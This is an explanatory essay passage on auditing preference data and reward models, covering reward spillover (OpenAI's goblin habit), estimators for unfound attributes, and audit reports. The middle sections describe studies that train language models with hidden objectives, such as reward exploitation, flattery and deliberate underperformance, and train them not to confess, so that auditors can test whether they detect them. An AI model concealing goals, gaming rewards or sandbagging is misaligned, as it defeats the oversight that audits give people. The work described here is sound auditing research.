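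OpenAI didn't find the cause until after the release of GPT-5.4. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

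OpenAI could run this comparison only because people had noticed the goblins. Further searching found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The goblins also show a limit of the formula for optimization with a penalty. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so a reward that favors creatures only under the Nerdy personality should not change responses to other prompts. But in OpenAI's training runs, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. One likely reason is that a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt. OpenAI adds that later training reused some of the model's own outputs, which can spread a habit further.

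An attribute a reward model ignores could change through the same kind of spillover, even where the formula predicts no change. The effect can also outlast the reward that caused it. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex, the company's coding tool, noticed the goblins immediately. OpenAI added an instruction telling the model to avoid them.

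## Evidence that would raise confidence in an audit

An auditor can gather evidence about how much her audit missed, which the audit's result cannot show. She can test her method on attributes that someone has hidden on purpose, use how often known attributes turn up to estimate how many remain unfound, and look for problems outside the dataset.

### Hiding an attribute to see who finds it

The most direct test is to plant something in a dataset or a model and see whether auditors who do not know what it is can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a language model with a hidden objective of exploiting its reward signal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams detected the objective. Four teams are too few to give a reliable rate, since that result is compatible with a true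 success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%, and a team that has learned the answer cannot take the same test again. In a different test, access to the models' prompts and answers alone was not enough to identify the models that deliberately underperformed.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained each copy of Llama-3.3-70B to show one of 14 behaviors, such as flattery, deferring to users who are wrong, or withholding information from users who might harm animals. They planted each behavior in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and the agent made 16 runs per model with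 each set of tools.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second language model to write many text openings for the audited model to continue. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used on preference data, made little difference overall but helped in particular cases. For one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs without them and 8 of 16 with them.

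Someone could run the same kind of test on a preference dataset. Suppose a colleague of the medical auditor rewrites one response in each of 500 pairs so that the two responses recommend care at different costs, then labels the cheaper option as preferred in most of them. The auditor has to find this preference without being told about it. To test for constant attributes, the colleague could instead delete every pair that differs on privacy and ask the auditor what the dataset lacks. This is harder to score, because there is no end to what a dataset lacks. A limit of ten guesses would at least force the auditor to decide which gaps matter most.

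### How far a detection rate carries over

Suppose the auditor finds 18 of 20 planted attributes, a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 99%. She also finds 18 attributes that nobody planted. The test does not establish her detection rate for unplanted attributes. If it is also 90%, she has missed about 2 of 20, but if it is 50%, she has missed about 18 of 36.

Tests with planted attributes leave room for doubt because someone has to think of an attribute before planting it. The tests therefore leave out attributes nobody has thought of, which are the ones a certificate would have to rule out. Results also depend on how the attributes are planted. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success rate, averaged across tools, was 51.3% for the easiest combination of training methods and 22.2% for the hardest, with the same 14 behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow,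 deliberate training may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops on its own.

Detection rates can also fall when there is more to find. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on programs with a known number of security flaws. In C programs, Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each file had one, but 39% when each had nine. An auditor who reliably finds one planted attribute might similarly stop looking too early in a dataset with many unplanted ones.

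Problems that other researchers have documented make a more natural test. Ravuru and Srivastava ran their search for superficial patterns on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The search rediscovered two known biases, including that words like "never" tend to go with contradictions. But known biases are ones that somebody was able to find, and the language model that proposed the patterns may have been trained on text describing these two.

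Still, a search that finds nothing is more informative when its detection rate is good. In the earlier example of patient interviews, finding nothing in the first round meant little because the interviews might have been poor. The auditor can test how good they are by planting known concerns and checking how many the interviews detect, as long as those concerns resemble the ones the auditor might be missing.

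### What the overlap between two audits reveals

An auditor can also estimate the number of missing attributes without planting any. Suppose two people audit the medical dataset separately. The first reports 20 relevant attributes, the second reports 15, and 10 are in both reports. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's attributes. If she also found half of all the relevant attributes, there are 30 in total. The two reports name 25 between them, so 5 would be missing from both.

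This method is called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses it to estimate unreported deaths by comparing official records with church records. If *a* deaths are in both sources, *b* only in the official records and *c* only in the church records, the estimated number missing from both is *bc*/*a*. For the two audits, the estimate is 10 × 5/10, or 5.

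The formula assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that appearing in one does not make an entry more likely to appear in the other. The Bohol researchers found two of their official sources so interdependent that they merged them before comparing sources. Two auditors' lists of attributes are similarly interdependent if both auditors ask the same language model to propose them.

Suppose there are 40 relevant attributes, 20 easy to find and 20 hard, and each auditor finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each reports 18 attributes, and 13 of these are in both reports. The formula gives a total of 18 × 18/13, or about 25. Together the auditors have found 23, so they would conclude that they missed about 2, when they actually missed 17.

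The estimate can also be too high if the second auditor reads the first report and deliberately looks for other attributes, because the overlap shrinks. If reports of 20 and 15 attributes had 2 in common instead of 10, the estimated total would be 150.

It is worse for two auditors to share a vocabulary than to share a tendency to find the easy attributes. Suppose there are 60 relevant attributes, but the language model both auditors use can express only 30 of them. The first auditor finds two-thirds of those 30 and the second finds half, independently. They report 20 and 15, with 10 in common, and estimate a total of 30. This is the correct total for the attributes they could have found, but it leaves out the other 30, which neither auditor could have reported.

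Security testing suggests that language models tend to find the same things. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), several models reviewed programs for security flaws. In one program, every model found the same four flaws, including a password written into the code, in all 25 repetitions. A conventional tool that analyzes code without running it found others, so counting the repetitions as independent audits would make an incomplete list look complete. The company that published the test sells this tool and used its findings as the standard, so the comparison cannot show what the tool missed.

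A third audit helps to check whether two others are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason, but found only one study that used three. Three audits still require an assumption. They yield seven counts, one for each combination of auditors who found an attribute, and the auditors must infer the eighth, which is the number of attributes that nobody found. According to *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021), models that fit the observed counts identically can give arbitrarily different totals, and the assumption that links observed to unobserved cases is untestable. The paper advises researchers who cannot justify such an assumption not to publish an estimate.

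### Attributes that turn up only once

An auditor with many reports can pool them and look at the rarest findings. Suppose she gives random batches of pairs to a group of auditors and collects 60 reports, each naming one attribute. The reports name 30 different attributes, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next report names a new attribute by dividing the number of attributes named only once by the number of reports, as *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* explains for animal species. Here the estimate is 12/60, or 0.20. This is because, if each report is set aside in turn, 12 of the 60 name an attribute that none of the other 59 reports names.

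Sixty reports are too few for much precision. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general guarantee for this estimate. With n reports, the error is at most

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − γ. For 60 reports and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.67, so the guarantee allows any value from 0 to 0.87. The true error is usually smaller, because the formula has to hold for every possible distribution. To guarantee a margin of 0.1, the auditor would need about 2,600 reports.

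The statistician Anne Chao devised a formula that estimates how many species a survey has missed. *An Algebraic Derivation of Chao's Estimator of the Number of Species* gives it as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ is the number of species seen once and f₂ the number seen twice. The audit found 30 attributes, 12 of them seen once and 6 seen twice, so the formula estimates that it missed 144/12, or 12, and that there are at least about 42 in all.

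The formula is exact, on average, if all attributes are equally easy to find. If each gets λ reports on average, the Poisson distribution gives the shares of attributes with zero, one and two reports as e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Squaring the second share and dividing by twice the third gives the first. If some attributes are harder to find than others, the formula underestimates the number missed. Users of the method consider a reliable minimum more useful than an inaccurate best guess, as in *Saved in translation?*, which applies the method to lost medieval literature.

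Both estimates depend heavily on the attributes reported only once, and some of these may be mistakes. If 6 of the 12 are false reports from a language model, the auditor has 54 genuine reports of 24 attributes. The Good–Turing estimate then falls from 0.20 to 0.11, and Chao's minimum falls from 42 to 27. Biologists face the same problem when sequencing errors look like rare microbes, and *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* proposes a way to correct the count of species seen once. An auditor can do something simpler and reread the pairs behind each of the 12 reports.

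The estimates also depend on how finely the auditor divides attributes. If she merges the 12 that appear once into 6 broader ones, each of the 6 appears twice, and both estimates of what is missing fall to zero. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories can only lower such an estimate. They sorted recordings from wearable sensors into 14 activities, and then into 78 categories by adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement. The estimated share of situations with too few examples rose with each refinement and reached about 95% with a still finer division. An estimate of what an audit missed therefore means little without the auditor's definitions of the attributes she counted.

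### Experience from software testing and AI evaluation

Software testers have used these estimates for years. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to try to make it crash. He treated each path an input can take through the code as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs to an image-processing program, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 447 in 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had fallen to about 0.8 in a million.

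After 12 hours, Chao's formula put the total at about 6,370 paths. By the end of a week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408, so the early estimate, meant as a minimum, was probably almost a thousand too high. This is probably because the formula assumes random sampling, whereas the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths. Auditors who follow up their own leads also sample non-randomly. Böhme also notes that the estimates apply only to inputs this fuzzer can generate. An audit is similarly limited to attributes its vocabulary can describe.

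A tester who continually recalculates such an estimate and stops as soon as it looks good will tend to stop when luck has made it look too good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for AI systems. Its method uses an imaginary gambler who bets before each test session that no new kind of failure will appear. In a simplified version, she starts with $1. A session without a new kind of failure multiplies her money by 1.1, and a session with one multiplies it by 0.1.

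If the chance of a new failure is 10%, the gambler's money on average neither grows nor shrinks, since 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If the chance is higher, her money shrinks on average. So if the chance stays at 10% or more, the probability that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every session, stop when the gambler has $20, and be 95% confident that the chance of a new failure is below 10%. This takes at least 32 sessions. The full method averages over many bet sizes and starting times, because early sessions often show several new failures, which would ruin a gambler who started immediately.

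Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 kinds. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. When a language model did most of the labeling, the tester needed only 896 verified labels but 8,943 sessions. That version requires every real failure to have some chance of receiving a verified label. If the language model never recognized indiscretion as a failure and nobody checked its work, the estimated chance of a new kind of failure would keep falling however many indiscreet answers the assistant gave.

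They also acknowledge that a bound on how often new failures occur does not limit how bad those failures are. The estimates are also harder to apply to preference data, because they describe what a random sample would contain, and training does not sample randomly. Strong optimization can make a rare kind of response very common, as in the earlier example with three responses. If an auditor shows that unseen attributes affect at most 2% of responses, her result covers only the model she sampled.

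### The rule of three

If the auditor can name an attribute, she can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on the share of pairs that differ on it. Suppose she reads 1,000 pairs and finds none that differ on privacy. If a share p of all pairs differed, the probability of finding none would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/1000. She can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of all pairs differ on privacy. When a sample of n pairs contains none that differ, the 95% limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

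For a preference dataset, this limit means that at most about 30 of the 10,000 medical pairs differ on privacy. With 30 pairs, the standard error of the privacy weight is at least 0.37, which is too large to reveal a moderate preference. The rule is reassuring when the auditor samples the assistant's answers instead. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen answers discloses a relative's illness, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers to similar prompts do.

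Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that do not occur in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can also apply it to subgroups, where the limit is often much weaker. If only 40 of the auditor's 1,000 pairs concern a third person's health, the limit for those pairs is 3/40, or 7.5%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing any conclusion from zero cases. If the auditor notices only 60% of the pairs that differ on privacy, the limit for 1,000 pairs rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. If she cannot recognize indiscretion, finding no cases sets no limit. Checking many attributes also makes the limits less precise. To be 95% confident in 200 limits at once, she would have to replace 3/n with about 8.3/n.

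### Evidence from people and from new responses

Complaints can reveal attributes that no auditor had thought of, as when users' objections to an overfamiliar model led OpenAI to discover the goblins. But complaints come only from people who notice a problem and bother to report it, so a lack of complaints about privacy is weak evidence that the assistant respects privacy. The explanations that matched none of Movva and colleagues' features would also be worth checking for missed attributes.

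Interviews with a random sample of patients are more informative. By the same rule of three used for pairs, a concern that 5% of patients would mention has about a 95% chance of coming up at least once in 60 interviews, and the auditor does not have to name it in advance. That chance applies to each concern separately. If there are ten such concerns and patients mention them independently, the chance of missing at least one is more than a third. Interviews also miss concerns that patients do not think to mention.

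Auditors with different backgrounds tend to miss different things. A privacy lawyer reading the medical dataset would probably think of discretion before length. Audits with different tools also tend to miss different things. With ordinary chat, the agent in *AuditBench* found the animal welfare behavior in 60 of 64 runs and deference to mistaken users in only 17. When it also had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool, it found the animal welfare behavior in 37 runs and the deference in 41. Neither set of tools was better for both behaviors, so a developer would learn more by using each separately than by repeating one.

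An auditor can also create the variation that a dataset lacks by rewriting responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another, then tested each explanation this way. If an explanation is right, adding the behavior it names to the lower-scoring response should raise that response's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower its score. At best, 48.4% of the explanations passed both tests. When GPT-4o wrote the explanations without special training, 35 to 38% passed. A plausible explanation is therefore quite likely to be wrong, and an audit that relies on a language model's untested explanations should count for less.

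This method looks for behaviors that are more pronounced in the higher-scoring response, so it would miss an attribute that both responses share. But an auditor who suspects such an attribute could test it with the same kind of rewriting. She could take the answer that advises the man to tell the whole office about his sister's epilepsy, change only that sentence so that it advises him to ask his sister first, and give both versions to the reward model and to a group of patients. Comparing the model's scores with the patients' choices would show whether training would encourage the answer patients prefer. Asking a model for diverse responses would vary more attributes at once, though only those the model associates with the request.

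### Comparing outputs before and after optimization

A developer can also look for neglected attributes by comparing the assistant's answers from before and after it was trained against the reward model. She gives both versions the same prompts, hides which version wrote each answer, and asks readers to describe any consistent differences. A second group of readers checks those differences on new prompts, since some will be coincidences.

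Comparing a model's answers from before and after training can reveal an attribute that was constant in the preference dataset, because the comparison doesn't use the judges' choices. If training has made nearly every answer indiscreet, two new answers will rarely differ in discretion, but a new answer will often differ from an old one. Detecting smaller changes requires larger samples. If the share of discreet answers falls from 55% to 44%, a comparison of 100 answers from each version could easily miss the change. With 300 from each, the difference is 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance.

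The comparison can include the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Sheshadri and colleagues describe work by Julian Minder and others in which an AI agent compared this activity before and after training. The agent inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. But the models in that study were narrowly trained, and the changes may be harder to interpret in a reward model that combines many attributes.

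Before training, a developer can run a version of this test that takes fewer resources. For each prompt, the original model writes 16 answers, and readers compare the one the reward model scores highest with another picked at random. If the highest-scoring answers are consistently less discreet, the developer learns of the problem before optimization makes it worse.

None of these comparisons reveals a fault that both sets of answers share. If the original and trained assistants both recommend care that patients can't afford, readers will find no difference in cost. Readers may also miss a change that matters to somebody else, so they should include people like those the assistant will serve.

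### What an audit report could state

A developer with this evidence can publish a report that is more useful than a claim of completeness. The table shows an example for the medical dataset, with invented results.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 40 attributes from interviews with 60 patients in the first country, plus any that the named language model could describe; full definitions attached |
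| Variation found | Accuracy differs in 6,100 of 10,000 pairs; privacy differs in none of 1,000 sampled pairs, so in at most 0.3% |
| Detection rate | Auditors found 18 of 20 planted attributes (95% interval: 68% to 99%), each present in 5% of pairs |
| Estimated remainder | 30 attributes found in 60 reports, 12 of them once and 6 twice; at least 12 more that these auditors could have found |
| Repeat the audit if | The patients, the source of responses or the base model changes, or training changes the assistant's answers noticeably |

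The vocabulary entry should include the procedure for assigning labels as well as the list of attributes, because the procedure can determine the result. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) classifies the reasoning failures of twelve language models. Half of the failures fit more than one category, and the procedure assigned each of these to whichever matching category it tested for first. Swapping the order of two tests changed the most common category for eleven of the twelve models. Similarly, an auditor who labels a response "polite" before checking whether it is discreet could overlook its discretion.

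An audit should report separately how much each attribute varied between the compared responses and how strongly judges preferred it, so that readers can tell an attribute the judges ignored from one they never had a chance to choose on. If it reports a detection rate for planted attributes, it should also describe those attributes. Detecting 18 out of 20 is impressive if they were subtle and rare, but much less so if they were as obvious as emojis.

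The raw counts behind the estimated number of missed attributes are more useful than the estimate itself, because readers who doubt that the auditors were independent can recalculate it. It would also help to show how the number of attributes found grew as the auditors read more pairs. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published lists of language-model errors usually give only a final count, such as 17 categories from more than 10,000 failures. It proposes drawing repeated samples of different sizes and plotting how many categories each one contains. A curve that is still rising shows that reading more would reveal more categories, while a flat curve shows only that the same method would find few others.

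The conditions for repeating the audit must include changes outside the dataset. If the developer starts selling the medical assistant in the second country, where patients pay for specialists, the auditor should interview patients there and check whether the cost of care differs between the two responses in any pair, even though no response or label has changed.
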